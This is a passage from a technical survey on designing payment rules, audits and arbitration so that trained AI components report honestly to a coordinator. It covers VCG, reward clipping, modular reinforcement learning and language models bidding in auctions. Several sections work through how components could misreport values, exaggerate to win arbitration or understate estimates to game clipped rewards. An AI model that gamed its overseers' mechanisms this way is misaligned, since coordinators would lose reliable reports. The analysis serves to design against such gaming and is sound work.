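To keep component 1 honest, the coordinator must choose B when component 2's values are (0, 5, 0) and A when they are (0, 6, 9). Component 2 also has a price list, which can depend only on component 1's report, and that report is the same in both cases. Component 2 will accept B in the first case only if B costs it at most 5 more than A, and it will accept A in the second case only if B costs it at least 6 more than A. No price list can meet both conditions, so one of the two components can gain by lying.

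This clash can't occur with two rooms. One of the rooms is always free under VCG, so component 1 only has to compare the price of its preferred room with a single number, the most it would pay to avoid the other. In the three-room example, the clash arises when component 2 wants C, because B then has a price too.

Ma and colleagues use this kind of clash in a general proof. They first extend Roberts's theorem to parallel utilities, with willingness to pay in place of value. The extended theorem fixes the price list each component faces when all the others have parallel utility. A component's own report can't change its prices, so it faces the same list even if its own utility isn't parallel. They then use a clash like the one in the table to exclude every rule that gives weight to two components when one of them might have non-parallel utility.

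Their theorem applies when there are at least three outcomes and each component's possible utilities include a full range of parallel ones, such as every quasi-linear utility. All but at most one of the components must also have at least one possible utility that isn't parallel. (Utility must always fall continuously as the payment rises, and a large enough payment must outweigh any outcome.) Only a *fixed-price dictatorship* then meets all of the following conditions:

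- Honesty is a dominant strategy.
- The mechanism doesn't choose at random.
- Every outcome can win under some reports.
- An honest component never ends up worse off than with its worst outcome free of charge.
- The coordinator never pays a component.

In a fixed-price dictatorship, one component picks its favourite outcome from a price list that no component's report can change. If two components are certain to have parallel utility, the coordinator can avoid a dictatorship by running VCG between those two, but this is little better because it ignores all the others. If the mechanism must also be efficient, meaning that no other outcome and payments could make anyone better off without making someone else worse off, it must be a dictatorship if even one component has one possible utility that is not parallel.

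The theorem assumes that the coordinator never pays the components, so it does not apply to a coordinator that can subsidise them. In the three-room example, the coordinator could give component 1 a lump sum of 4 whatever happens. Component 1 can then always get a utility of at least 4 from the cheapest room on its list. Room A is better than that only if component 1's payment, after subtracting the lump sum, is below 4, and payments in that range count in full. Component 1 can therefore report its values of 8, 4 and 0 truthfully. If its values could be further apart, the lump sum would have to be larger.

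Trained policies can't refuse to take part, so their coordinator has another option. It can charge component 1 a fixed 4 every time, so that all further payments count at half strength. The trade-off is then stable whatever the component's values are. This drops the condition that protects honest components from loss, but that hardly matters when the loss is only a number in a training objective.

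Neither trick works if the strength of payment depends on the outcome in a way known only to the component. Ma and colleagues consider components for which payment can have either of two strengths under each outcome, in any combination and with any values for the outcomes. Even if the coordinator can pay subsidies and force components to take part, fixed-price dictatorships are the only deterministic mechanisms that make honesty a dominant strategy and let every outcome win. This holds even if the two strengths are arbitrarily close and the coordinator knows both, as long as it doesn't know which one applies to each outcome.

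This could happen if the coordinator settles charges when the robot arrives and the components discount later payments. A charge then counts for less if the room is far away. If the coordinator knows the distances and the discount rate, it can restore a stable trade-off by scaling up the charges for distant rooms, but it can't do this if only the components know the distances.

### Clipping, saturation and caps

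Designers often limit or reshape training rewards to keep learning stable. The effect on truthfulness depends on where in the calculation they do it.

Nehama shows that utility $\varphi(v - z)$, where $v$ is the value of the outcome, $z$ is the payment and $\varphi$ is strictly increasing, leads to exactly the same choices as $v - z$. A designer can therefore subtract the payment from the value and pass the result through a strictly increasing curve that levels off, and honest reports stay optimal as long as the outcome and the payment are certain.

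Clipping the total is less safe because it flattens the curve. In the earlier example, a component lies by reporting 6 for a room worth 4, pays 5 and loses 1. If the training code replaces every negative total with zero, the lie earns 0, the same as an honest report, so the component has no incentive to choose one over the other.

Limiting the payment alone can make lying profitable. If the code caps every deduction at 3, the same lie gets the component a room worth 4 for a payment that counts as only 3. The designer can fix this by halving both the task rewards and the payments, which lowers the charge to 2.5, below the cap.

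A payment that loses strength gradually, like component 1's payments above 4, makes the trade-off unstable. The coordinator can correct for this by choosing a charge that has the intended effect after the loss. When component 1 should bear a charge of 9, the coordinator charges it 14, which counts as $4 + 10/2 = 9$. Nehama notes that his results extend to any continuous, strictly increasing response to payment without an upper limit, provided the designer knows each component's response. This is a strong requirement, but he points out that the quasi-linear model already assumes the designer knows how participants respond to payment. The requirement is easy to meet for a component whose training code the designer wrote.

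Budgets have the opposite effect: they can shrink the premium as B's price rises. Suppose a component has only 3 to spend, and A is worth 6 to it and B is worth 4. It would pay 2 more for A than for B when B is free, 1 more when B costs 2, and nothing more when B costs 3.

A budget does no harm in a second-price auction for a single slot, because the component can bid the lower of its value and its budget. Several different slots are also manageable if each component can use only one and doesn't care who gets the rest, which restricts preferences enough that the dictatorship theorem doesn't apply. The coordinator can charge the lowest prices at which every component can have the slot it likes best given those prices. Ma and colleagues note that this rule is truthful however utility falls with payment. *Equity in auction design with unit-demand agents and non-quasilinear preferences* (2026)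 adds that it is the only truthful rule that leaves honest participants no worse off, wastes nothing, pays no subsidies and treats identical participants equally.

The problem is worse when a component can win several slots. *Egalitarian-equivalent and strategy-proof mechanisms in homogeneous multi-object allocation problems* (2025) reports Shinozaki's result that when bidders for packages of items have hard budgets, no mechanism can be truthful and efficient while also leaving honest bidders no worse off and paying no subsidies.

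A coordinator that doesn't know a component's budget could ask for it, but the component can misreport that too. *Expressive mechanisms for equitable rent division on a budget* (2019) studies housemates who divide rooms and rent and can report how much paying over budget hurts them. If they can exaggerate this without limit, they may settle on an inefficient division. Limiting how far they can exaggerate is necessary and sufficient to ensure that they reach only divisions in which nobody would truly prefer another's room at its rent.

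### When payments are uncertain

Reshaping the total is harmless only when the component knows what it will get. If the result is uncertain, the component maximises the average of the reshaped total, so the reshaping can change which report is best. Nehama's results cover only deterministic mechanisms, and he leaves random ones as an open problem.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, so a trained component is indifferent to risk unless the designer builds a risk preference into the reward. Outside firms may be averse to risk from the start, and the variance of Zhou and colleagues' audited payments would then be a problem. Agent A, with its estimate of 0.80, averages 1.09 by being honest but loses 0.55 in the 70% of rounds without an audit. If its owner counts a loss twice as heavily as a gain, honesty is worth only 0.705 to the owner. The agent has the best material,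 but it would do better by reporting 0.54, which drops it out of the top two, avoids the pivot charge and earns 0.772 from the accuracy score alone.

Clipping also interferes with audited scores. At an audit rate of 0.3, the coordinator divides each score by 0.3, so a good Brier score of 0.96 becomes a payment of 3.2. If the training code clips this part of the reward at 1, every score above 0.3 earns 1. Any report from 0.17 to 0.83 earns that amount whatever the outcome, so a component with an estimate of 0.55 loses nothing by reporting 0.80. A component with an estimate of 0.95 gains by understating it, because it receives an average of about 0.97 per audit for reporting honestly and 1 for reporting 0.83. The designer can prevent this by first multiplying every score by 0.3, so that no payment exceeds 1, but this also reduces the component's loss from any misreport to 30% of its unclipped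 size.

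## What can a coordinator do with components it cannot pay?

Payments do not help a coordinator if the components ignore them or if it has no access to the quantity they maximise. Designers of modular reinforcement learning systems have mostly not used payments. They split a task among components called modules, each with its own reward function, and the coordinator (here called an arbitrator) combines the modules' preferences to pick each action. Splitting the task makes learning easier. In the simulated rabbit's world from the first section, the rabbit, the food and the wolf can each be on any of 25 squares, which makes 15,625 combinations. FindFood only has to learn about the rabbit and the food, and AvoidWolf about the rabbit and the wolf, so each has only 625 combinations to learn.

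### Why even honest preferences are hard to combine

Bhat, Isbell and Mateas (2006), in *On the Difficulty of Modular Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Partial Programming*, proved an impossibility result for modules with conflicting goals. As Simpkins and Isbell summarise it, a good rule for choosing actions would meet five conditions:

- *Universality*: the rule works for any set of modules, whatever values they give to the actions.
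- *Unanimity*: if every module prefers the same action, the coordinator picks it.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: the choice between actions A and B depends only on the modules' values for A and B, so it stays the same if some action C becomes available.
- *Scale invariance*: multiplying all of one module's values by the same positive number doesn't change the choice.
- *Non-dictatorship*: no module gets its way every time.

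With three or more actions, no rule meets all five. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections. (Strictly, the choice must also stay the same when a constant is added to all of one module's values. If all values were positive and only their scale were unknown, the coordinator could rank actions by the product of the modules' values and meet the other conditions.)

An example shows how the conditions collide:

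| | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Module 1 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Module 2 | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| Module 3 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

If the coordinator adds the values, B wins by 28 to 20. But if the programmer of module 1 had used numbers ten times as large, A would win by 110 to 109, so the result depends on the scale each programmer chooses. The coordinator could instead rescale each module's values to run from 0 to 1, but then the choice between A and B depends on whether C is available, even though the coordinator never chooses C. B wins by 2.8 to 2 when C is available, but when it isn't, modules 1 and 2 each give 1 to A and 0 to B, and A wins by 2 to 1.

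The theorem applies even if the coordinator can see every module's true values, because it still doesn't know how one module's units compare with another's. If it did know, it could add up honest reports, but any module could still gain by exaggerating, which is the problem the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem addresses. Rescaling the values doesn't stop modules from gaining this way either. If module 1 reports 10, 0 and 5 in the example, the rescaled totals are 2 for A and 1.9 for B, so module 1 gets its favourite.

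Bhat and colleagues suggested treating arbitration as scheduling. The coordinator no longer compares how strongly the modules prefer different actions, and the programmer explicitly states the trade-offs between the modules' goals. The researchers argued for a "benevolent dictator", a special module that makes the choice, but left open how it should choose.

### Coordinators that learn which module to follow

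In *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, Simpkins (2017) works through a case in which the wolf stands between the rabbit and the food. The table gives each module's value for a step in either direction, with a small arithmetic error in the original corrected.

| | Right, towards the wolf | Left, away from it |
|---|---|---|
| FindFood | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| AvoidWolf | −0.40 | 0.95 |
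| Total | 0.40 | 1.57 |
| Total with FindFood's rewards multiplied by ten | 7.60 | 7.15 |

With comparable rewards, the rabbit moves left. After the rescaling, it moves right and the wolf eats it.

Simpkins and Isbell's alternative, Arbi-Q, ignores the modules' values. The coordinator is itself a reinforcement learner that only decides which module chooses the next action. Its own reward is 1 when the rabbit eats, 0 when it meets the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step. In the example, it learns that letting AvoidWolf decide is worth 0.95 and letting FindFood decide is worth 0.50. Multiplying AvoidWolf's rewards by ten made the rabbit perform worse when the modules' values were added, but not under Arbi-Q. Arbi-Q gives up non-dictatorship, since the coordinator is the dictator.

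The designer therefore has to write a reward function for the whole task. Arbi-Q also misses compromises, because it can only take an action that some module ranks first. *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Anand and colleagues, 2021) later found this to be a serious handicap in tests. In its version of the rabbit's world, the predator is nearly always close behind. The rabbit ignores the predator when the food module is in control and doesn't collect food when the other module is.

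Gupta and colleagues' own method, GRACIAS, goes back to adding values, but the coordinator learns a weight between 0 and 1 for each module in each state $s$. It takes the action $a$ with the highest

$$\sum_i w_i(s)\,Q_i(s,a),$$

where $Q_i$ is module $i$'s value estimate, and it adjusts the weights to increase the reward for the whole task. They compared the methods on a racetrack task, the rabbit's world and the Atari game Qbert, with five training runs for each method. In the rabbit's world, they also tried five different sets of reward scales. Plain addition did poorly on many of them. Arbi-Q was indifferent to the scales but learned slowly and settled on inferior behaviour, while GRACIAS learned good behaviour on all five. In Qbert, plain addition failed even with comparable rewards, probably because the importance of each module changes during the game. A single learner without modules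 eventually did about as well as GRACIAS, but needed more training.

Some modular systems also tolerate a change in what the modules' rewards measure. *Modular Reinforcement Learning For Cooperative Swarms* (2026) replaced the difference reward in a group of robots with a purely self-interested one. The modular learner performed as well as before, while a non-modular algorithm got much worse, though the paper does not explain why.

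Neither Simpkins and Isbell nor Gupta and colleagues tested a module that misreports on purpose. Arbi-Q doesn't use the modules' values, so exaggerating them would have no effect. But the module in control still chooses the action, and it could steer the rabbit into situations where the coordinator usually gives that module control again.

GRACIAS is more exposed to exaggeration. It can cancel a constant exaggeration by giving the module a smaller weight, just as it does when a programmer has used large rewards, but not one that occurs only when the situation looks ordinary to the coordinator. A module could also respond to each cut in its weight by exaggerating more. Gupta and colleagues' convergence argument requires the modules to learn faster than the coordinator, so that their values have almost settled whenever it adjusts the weights. A strategic module would benefit from this difference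 in speed.

### Restricted preferences and lotteries

A coordinator can sometimes guarantee honesty without payments if it knows enough about what the components could prefer. Blanchard and Jaillet mention *single-peaked* preferences, where the outcomes lie along a line and each component likes an outcome less the further it is from its ideal point. With such preferences, honesty is a dominant strategy if the coordinator picks the middle report. Suppose three modules share a robot and their ideal speeds are 2, 5 and 9. If they all report honestly, the robot travels at 5. If the module that prefers 9 reports 20 instead, the robot still travels at 5. That module can change the outcome only by reporting less than 5, which slows the robot further.

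If every module loses the same amount for each unit of distance from its ideal, the middle report also gives the lowest total loss, so payments couldn't improve on it. But the rule doesn't account for how strong each preference is. If the module that prefers 9 loses ten times as much per unit as the others, the total loss is 43 at a speed of 5 and only 11 at a speed of 9. With payments, the coordinator could learn about this difference and choose 9.

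Conitzer and Sandholm (2002), in *Complexity of Mechanism Design*, generalise the idea. Their coordinator lists every set of preferences each component might have, with its probability, and a computer searches for the best truthful rule for that list. The rule doesn't have to work for preferences outside the list, so the general impossibility theorems may not apply. If the rule must be deterministic, the problem is NP-complete even with two components, so no known method solves all large cases in a reasonable time.

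The search is easy if the coordinator can use lotteries, which assign a probability to each outcome for each combination of reports. The conditions for honesty are linear inequalities in these probabilities, so linear programming finds the best rule. Because deterministic rules are a special case of lotteries, this rule is at least as good as the best deterministic one, and it can be better.

To see why, suppose a robot can go to room A, B or C. Component 1 values the rooms at either (5, 4, 0) or (20, 4, 0), with equal probability, and only component 1 knows which. Component 2 values them at (0, 10, 0), and the coordinator knows this. The robot should go to B in the first case, for a total of 14, and to A in the second, for a total of 20. VCG would choose the right room in both cases, for an average total of 17.

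Without payments, a deterministic rule can't distinguish the two cases, because component 1 ranks the rooms in the same order in both and would always send whichever report led to A. The coordinator's best deterministic rule is to always choose B, for a total of 14. A lottery does better. If component 1 reports that A is worth 20, the robot goes to A with probability 0.8 and otherwise to C, which is useless to both components. When A is worth 5, this lottery is worth 4 to component 1, the same as B, so it gains nothing by lying. When A is worth 20, the lottery is worth 16, so component 1 prefers it to B and reports truthfully. The average total rises to 15. This is still 2 less than with payments, because the chance of going to C discourages lying by wasting value, whereas a payment would transfer that value to someone else.

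### A limited number of claims

When the same components compete repeatedly, the coordinator can make them use up something they will need later. Suppose two modules share a robot for four rounds, and each can make two priority claims in total. If only one module claims a round, it controls the robot for that round. If both or neither claim it, the coordinator tosses a coin. A claim is used up whether or not the module gets control. The table shows what happens when each module claims the two rounds that matter most to it.

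| Round | Value to module 1 | Value to module 2 | Claims | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 10 | Module 2 | Module 2 |
| 2 | 10 | 10 | Both | Coin toss |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | Neither | Coin toss |
| 4 | 10 | 2 | Module 1 | Module 1 |

Each module can expect 16, and the total of 32 is the highest possible.

If module 1 also claims round 1, which is worth only 2 to it, it gets a coin toss worth 1 on average instead of nothing. But it then has one claim left for its two important rounds. If it uses that claim in round 2, it faces a coin toss in round 4 and can expect 5 there instead of 10. Its expected total falls from 16 to 12, and the total for both modules falls from 32 to 24. The modules would also get a total of 24 if claims were unlimited and both claimed every round.

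A claim raises a module's chance of control in a given round by one half, whatever the other module does. The chance rises from zero to one half if the other module also claims, and from one half to one if it doesn't. A claim is therefore worth half the value of the round, so a module should save its claims for its most valuable rounds, unless the other module changes its later claims in response.

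Module 1 must also give enough weight to later rounds. If each round counted for less than about 58% as much as the one before, the immediate gain of 1 would outweigh the loss three rounds later. A policy trained only on its immediate reward would claim round 1.

Claims avoid the problem of incomparable scales because each module compares only its own rounds. Multiplying all of module 1's values by ten wouldn't change which rounds it claims. But for the same reason, the coordinator can't learn from claims which module values a round more. If round 2 were worth 100 to module 2 and 10 to module 1, both would still claim it, and the coin toss would yield 55 on average. With payments in a common unit, module 2 would win the round and the system would get 100.

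The number of claims must also match the number of important rounds. If each round has an even chance of being important, a module with 50 claims for 100 rounds will typically end up about five claims short or with five to spare. A module that runs short can't claim every important round, and one with spare claims can exaggerate the importance of other rounds without losing anything. Over 10,000 rounds, the typical mismatch is about 50 claims, which is 0.5% of rounds instead of 5%.

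A divisible artificial currency lets components express more than a yes or no, and organisations already use such currencies to share out computing time and food donations. Blanchard and Jaillet calculate how close any scheme without money can get to the result achievable with payments. Over $T$ rounds, the best mechanism loses at most on the order of $1/\sqrt{T}$ per round, whatever the components' values. The loss can be as small as about $1/T$ if components often value a round equally, or if their values vary smoothly over overlapping ranges. When components value a round almost equally, the coordinator can favour one of them with little loss, so it can use that round to reward past honesty or punish exaggeration.

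Blanchard and Jaillet's mechanism uses *promised utility*. The coordinator tracks how much future value it has promised each component, and adjusts that amount after every report so that honesty is an equilibrium. Gorokh and colleagues showed in 2021 that an artificial currency can get within about $1/T$ of the best result when there is a finite list of possible values, but honesty is then only approximately optimal. Blanchard and Jaillet show that if components must gain nothing by lying, the usual loss in that setting is of order $1/\sqrt{T}$.

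### Ethical theories with a voting budget

*Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (Ecoffet and Lehman, 2020) uses a budget because its components have no common unit. A separate sub-agent is trained for each of several ethical theories, such as one that counts only total well-being and one that forbids causing harm. The designer gives each theory a *credence*, the probability that it is correct, and wants the theory's influence to be proportional to that credence, regardless of the scale of the theory's rewards.

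In their first scheme, *Nash voting*, each theory has a sub-agent, and every sub-agent starts an episode with the same budget. At each step, it casts votes of any size for or against each action, and pays for them from its budget. The coordinator multiplies each sub-agent's votes by the credence in its theory and takes the action with the highest total. Reinforcement learning trains each sub-agent to cast votes that maximise its own theory's value.

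Ecoffet and Lehman found that tactical voting causes two faults in the scheme. First, it can miss compromises. Suppose one theory values actions A, B and C at 10, 0 and 9, and another values them at 0, 10 and 9. C is nearly the best action under both theories, but each may spend its whole budget on the action it values most, in which case C can't win. Second, the scheme is insensitive to stakes. Unspent votes are worthless once the episode ends, so a theory with little at stake gains nothing by leaving votes unspent, and a theory with a great deal at stake in that episode gets no extra influence.

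Training also often failed to reach a stable equilibrium, and in some cases there may not be one. Economists generally prefer a cost that rises with the square of the vote, but this made training less stable than a cost proportional to the vote. Ecoffet and Lehman also raise the possibility, which they didn't test, that a theory might create situations with high stakes for its rivals to make them use up their budgets.

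Their second scheme, *variance voting*, removes tactical voting by reading each theory's preferences directly from the values its sub-agent has learned. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, the coordinator takes the action that maximises

$$\sum_i C_i\,\frac{Q_i(s,a)-\mu_i(s)}{\sigma_i},$$

where $C_i$ is the credence, $\mu_i(s)$ is the theory's average value over all actions in state $s$, and $\sigma_i$ measures how much its values typically differ between actions. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ removes the scale.

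This works well for a designer who can inspect the components, because there are no reports to falsify, but it doesn't help when only the components' owners can see their learned values. If the coordinator had to ask for the values, module 1 in the three-module example could still get the action it values most by reporting 10, 0 and 5. Variance voting also violates the independence condition. In that example, making C available changes the choice from A to B, as it did when values were rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Ecoffet and Lehman found Nash voting more resistant to irrelevant alternatives than variance voting in their experiments.

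### Audits backed by exclusion

To set budgets or promised utilities well, the coordinator has to know how each component's values are distributed. Past reports are a poor guide if the components had reason to exaggerate. *Non-Monetary Mechanism Design without Priors* (Dai, Blanchard and Jaillet, 2025) uses audits instead of this knowledge. In each round, $K$ components report what a single resource is worth to them, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the coordinator gives it to one of them. The coordinator can then audit the winner, at a cost, to learn what the resource was really worth to it. Unlike the audits in Zhou and colleagues' mechanism, these don't determine a payment. The coordinator also can't take the resource back, so it can punish a component only by treating it worse in later rounds, for example by excluding it.

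A rough calculation shows why a few audits may be enough. Suppose an honest component expects to gain 0.2 per round, and a lie gains it at most 1 immediately. With 1,000 rounds left, an excluded component would lose 200, so an audit probability of 0.5% is enough to deter the lie. With ten rounds left, it would lose only 2, so the probability has to be 50%. In general, with $n$ rounds left, the probability has to be $5/n$. Adding up these probabilities gives about 27 audits over 1,000 rounds and 62 over a million, because the sum grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds. In the last few rounds, the threat of exclusion is too weak even if the coordinator audits every time, but the loss from those rounds doesn't grow with the total number of rounds.

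Dai and colleagues prove that their full mechanism's total loss of value compared with perfect information is at most of order $K^2$, however many rounds there are, and that it needs on the order of $K^3\log T$ audits. Without audits, even Blanchard and Jaillet's best mechanism can have a total loss that grows as $\sqrt{T}$. No mechanism in this setting can guarantee a total loss below order $K$, whereas VCG, which uses payments, would have no loss. Honesty is also no longer a dominant strategy, and Dai and colleagues show only that their mechanism has an equilibrium whose loss stays within the $K^2$ bound.

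Most of the difficulty comes from the 0.2 in the calculation. The coordinator needs to know how much each component stands to lose, but must estimate this from reports that the components may have manipulated. Dai and colleagues let components flag biased estimates, and prove that doing so is in the components' interest.

The threat of exclusion works on a component that gains from future rounds, such as a firm that wants more business or a policy trained on long-term reward. A coordinator that can audit before it hands over the resource has a stronger deterrent, because it can also withhold the resource from a component it catches lying.

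The main results assume that each component can determine exactly what the resource is worth to it and that an audit reveals the same number. Dai and colleagues extend them to audits that are noisy or that components can distort. Reports of probabilities are harder to audit. If a component reports a 0.80 chance that its answer is right and the answer turns out wrong, the coordinator can't tell whether the component deliberately misreported its estimate. Even a long record of results wouldn't distinguish a component that misreports from one that is badly calibrated, so excluding components with poor records would also remove some that had reported their estimates truthfully.

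## Do trained components respond to payments as the theory assumes?

Under most of the payment rules so far, a component earns the most by reporting honestly. The coordinator benefits only if the component finds the honest report, through training or by working through the rules, and if its estimate is useful. The second-price auction is a good test of whether components find the honest report, because the best strategy is simply to bid what winning is worth to them.

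### Learning to bid against other learners

*Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies two software agents that bid against each other in a long series of second-price auctions. Each agent learns by multiplicative weights, a standard method that gives every possible bid a weight and, after each auction, shifts weight towards the bids that would have earned more. Over many auctions, an agent earns nearly as much on average as it would have with the best fixed bid.

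In Kolumbus and Nisan's simulation, the slot is worth 1 to one agent and 0.5 to the other, so if both bid truthfully, the first would win and pay 0.5. The first agent did win almost every auction, but it paid only about 0.27 on average. Its bids ended up spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, while the other agent's ranged from 0 to 0.5. Kolumbus and Nisan proved that two agents of this kind always end up in such a pattern.

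The agents stop short of truthful bidding because moving closer to it would not earn them more. Once the first agent always bids above 0.5, all its bids earn the same, so it has no reason to prefer its truthful bid of 1 to 0.6. The second agent then loses with any bid up to 0.5, its truthful bid, so it might as well bid 0.1. Truthful bidding is a dominant strategy, but other bids may earn just as much against the rivals a component actually faces.

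This is harmless if the coordinator only wants to give the slot to the right component. But if it treats the losing bid as an estimate of value, or passes the price back to an earlier component as in the market for unfinished work, the figure it uses will be about half what it should be.

An owner can also exploit the low price by misinforming its own agent. Suppose the slot is worth 0.4 to one owner and 0.5 to its rival. If the first owner tells its agent the truth, the agent always loses. If the owner instead tells the agent that the slot is worth 1, the agent always wins, at an average price of 0.27, and the owner gains 0.13 per auction.

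In a first-price auction for one slot, if the agents use any of a broad class of learning algorithms and their bids converge, the agent with the higher value wins and pays about what the slot is worth to the other. Owners then have no reason to mislead their agents. This no longer holds if the auction sells two slots, one worth half as much as the other. When the owners have equal values and misreport them strategically, they keep 89% of the total value and the auctioneer gets 11%. The auctioneer gets 31% when the owners tell their agents the truth.

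Kolumbus and Nisan mention earlier work in which agents do learn to bid truthfully, provided they all bid at random for long enough at the start. When a rival bids at random, any untruthful bid sometimes earns less than a truthful one would, as in the markets that Chang and colleagues trained.

Aggarwal, Perlroth and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Truthful Auctions with Learning Agents*, showed that the runner-up can fail to learn truthful bidding in deterministic truthful auctions generally, and that an auctioneer can do better by randomising. To see why, suppose the coordinator occasionally ignores the rivals and offers the slot to one component at a random price between 0 and 1. The component gets the slot if its bid is above the price. If the slot is worth $v$ to it and it bids $b$, it expects

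$$v\,b - \tfrac{1}{2}b^2,$$

which is highest at $b=v$ and falls by $(b-v)^2/2$ for any other bid. This is half the loss under a Brier score, and it applies whatever the rivals do. The coordinator pays for it by sometimes giving the slot to a weaker component or to none.

Aggarwal and colleagues measure how far the auctioneer's revenue falls short of what a second-price auction with truthful bids would earn. Over $T$ auctions, the smallest achievable shortfall grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$ if the auctioneer must use the same auction throughout, and as $\sqrt{T}$ if it can change the auction over time without looking at the bids.

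The accuracy score in Zhou and colleagues' mechanism should help in the same way. It rises steadily as a component's report gets closer to its estimate, so a learning algorithm can improve the report in small steps.

### Language models as bidders

A language model can skip the trial and error if it understands the rules. In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran second-price auctions among three copies of the same model. The prompt gave each copy a random value of up to 49 for the item and told it to maximise its expected profit. The table shows the average gap between a bid and the bidder's value, as a percentage of the average value. The figure for people is estimated from published experiments.

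| Bidder | Average error |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% |
| People | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 54.9% |

People who don't bid their value usually bid too high, whereas most of the models bid too low. Showing the models the results of earlier auctions made no meaningful difference, so they didn't learn from experience as the simple agents did.

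Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, looked for the cause of the low bids in the short plans that older models wrote before bidding. The most common plan was to bid just below the item's value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. GPT-4o stated such a plan about equally often whether the winner paid the highest, second-highest or third-highest bid (in 66%, 68% and 60% of cases). It bid between 82% and 88% of its value under all three rules, so the payment rule made little difference to its bids. The models' bids matched the amounts in their plans almost exactly, so their mistake was choosing the wrong plan.

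Two changes reduced bidding errors. The first replaced the sealed bid with a rising price, so that each bidder only has to decide whether to stay in. This makes the auction *obviously strategy-proof*, meaning that whenever a bidder could depart from the honest strategy, the worst result of sticking to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. GPT-4o's average underbid fell from \$3.30 to \$0.50, and that of Gemma 3 27B, a small open model, fell from \$5.30 to \$0.30. The second stated in the prompt that a bid determines whether the bidder wins, but not what it pays. Across four models, this reduced the average error from \$3.20 to \$1.95.

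General encouragement to reason was less reliable. A prompt to think about the rivals' bids raised the average error from \$3.16 to \$3.93. Asking for the worst case of each bid raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43%, but had no clear effect on the bids. The statement about winning and paying was helpful, but none of the 600 plans that followed it repeated its point. A model's explanation is therefore a poor guide to whether it has grasped the rule, so a coordinator has to check the reports themselves.

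Newer models have largely closed the gap in this auction. Zhu and colleagues found that they bid close to truthfully without any help. A separate model judged that 45% of their plans explained why truthful bidding is safe, compared with 2.7% for the older models. Progress has been fast. *STEER* (Raman, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) tested 14 models, and the best, GPT-4 Turbo, did no better than guessing on questions that asked for the best response to another player's choice.

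But the second-price auction is a textbook example, so a model can bid truthfully in it by recalling the answer. Textbooks don't cover a payment rule designed for one AI system, and the models that Zhang and colleagues tested often missed the honest option when they had only a description of such a rule. Components that do well in a standard auction therefore still need to be tested on the rule that the coordinator will use.

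### Training on an accuracy score

The designer of a component can make the payment part of its training instead of describing it in a prompt. With a Brier score, raising the report $r$ slightly changes the score at a rate of $2(y-r)$, where $y$ is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answers of this kind are right with frequency $f$, the average rate is

$$2(f-r).$$

Training therefore pushes the report towards $f$, more strongly the further away it is. Unlike a losing bidder in a second-price auction, the component never has a range of equally good reports.

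The component's private estimate $q$ doesn't appear in this expression. Suppose a component puts its chance of being right at 0.55, but answers of that kind are right 70% of the time. If it responds to a promised Brier payment, it reports 0.55, because it expects that report to score best. Training on the same score moves the report to 0.70, even if nothing else in the component changes to match. This helps the coordinator as long as the tasks stay similar. On unfamiliar tasks, the report may follow a pattern that no longer holds, so good calibration on the training tasks isn't enough to show that the component will report well elsewhere.

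Gemp and colleagues' bidding networks learned to estimate their earnings in a related way, by training on a logarithmic score. The second-price markets used those estimates as the bids, so the networks could not learn whether truthful bidding was profitable.

A component keeps what it has learned after the payments end, because its weights stop changing when training stops. Further training can undo that learning, for example if the new reward depends on being selected. A language model can also react to a promise of credit for being selected without any change to its weights, as in Zhou and colleagues' tests. A designer who has trained a component to forecast accurately should therefore test it again with such promises in the prompt.

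### When components don't know their own abilities

A component may respond perfectly to payment and still have little to report. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026) gave six language models 93 real software problems and the commands that would test a solution. Before any attempt, each model stated its chance of solving the problem in one try and the number of tokens (the units of text it processes) it expected to use.

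| Model | Stated chance | Actual success | Expected tokens | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 76.5% | 80.6% | 14,774 | 35,820 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.8% | 77.4% | 18,333 | 53,085 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 92.9% | 80.6% | 1,801 | 55,969 |
| GPT-5.2 | 63.2% | 80.6% | 2,909 | 25,036 |
| GPT-5.2-pro | 66.3% | 79.6% | 2,647 | 3,970 |
| GPT-5-mini | 61.4% | 75.3% | 2,595 | 28,276 |

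The models were about equally capable, but their stated chances of success differed by more than 30 percentage points. Only the two Claude models forecast better than a constant guess of the average success rate, and their advantage was small. For the other four, a coordinator would have done better using past results instead of the reports. All six models underestimated their token use, Gemini by a factor of 31. A supplier that bid such an underestimate in good faith in a reverse auction could lose money on every job.

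Fradkin and Krishnan then simulated what these estimates would do in an auction that rewards truthful bids. One model at a time offers to do a job. It gets the job if its bid is below a random limit between \$0 and \$1, and receives the limit as its payment if it succeeds. If it fails, it loses \$2. With a stated chance of success $p$ and a token cost $c$, the model breaks even at a bid of

$$b = \frac{c + 2(1-p)}{p}.$$

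A program computed this bid from each model's own estimates, so every bid was truthful.

Ignoring token costs, a model that estimates its chance of success at 92.9%, Gemini's average, bids about \$0.15. A model that estimates 63.2%, GPT-5.2's average, bids \$1.16, which is above every possible limit. Both models solved 80.6% of the problems, but Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. GPT-5.2 earned \$0.006 per task. It could have earned \$0.385 if it had known exactly which problems it would solve. No model could know that, but GPT-5.2 would have won about half the auctions by bidding on its true average success rate.

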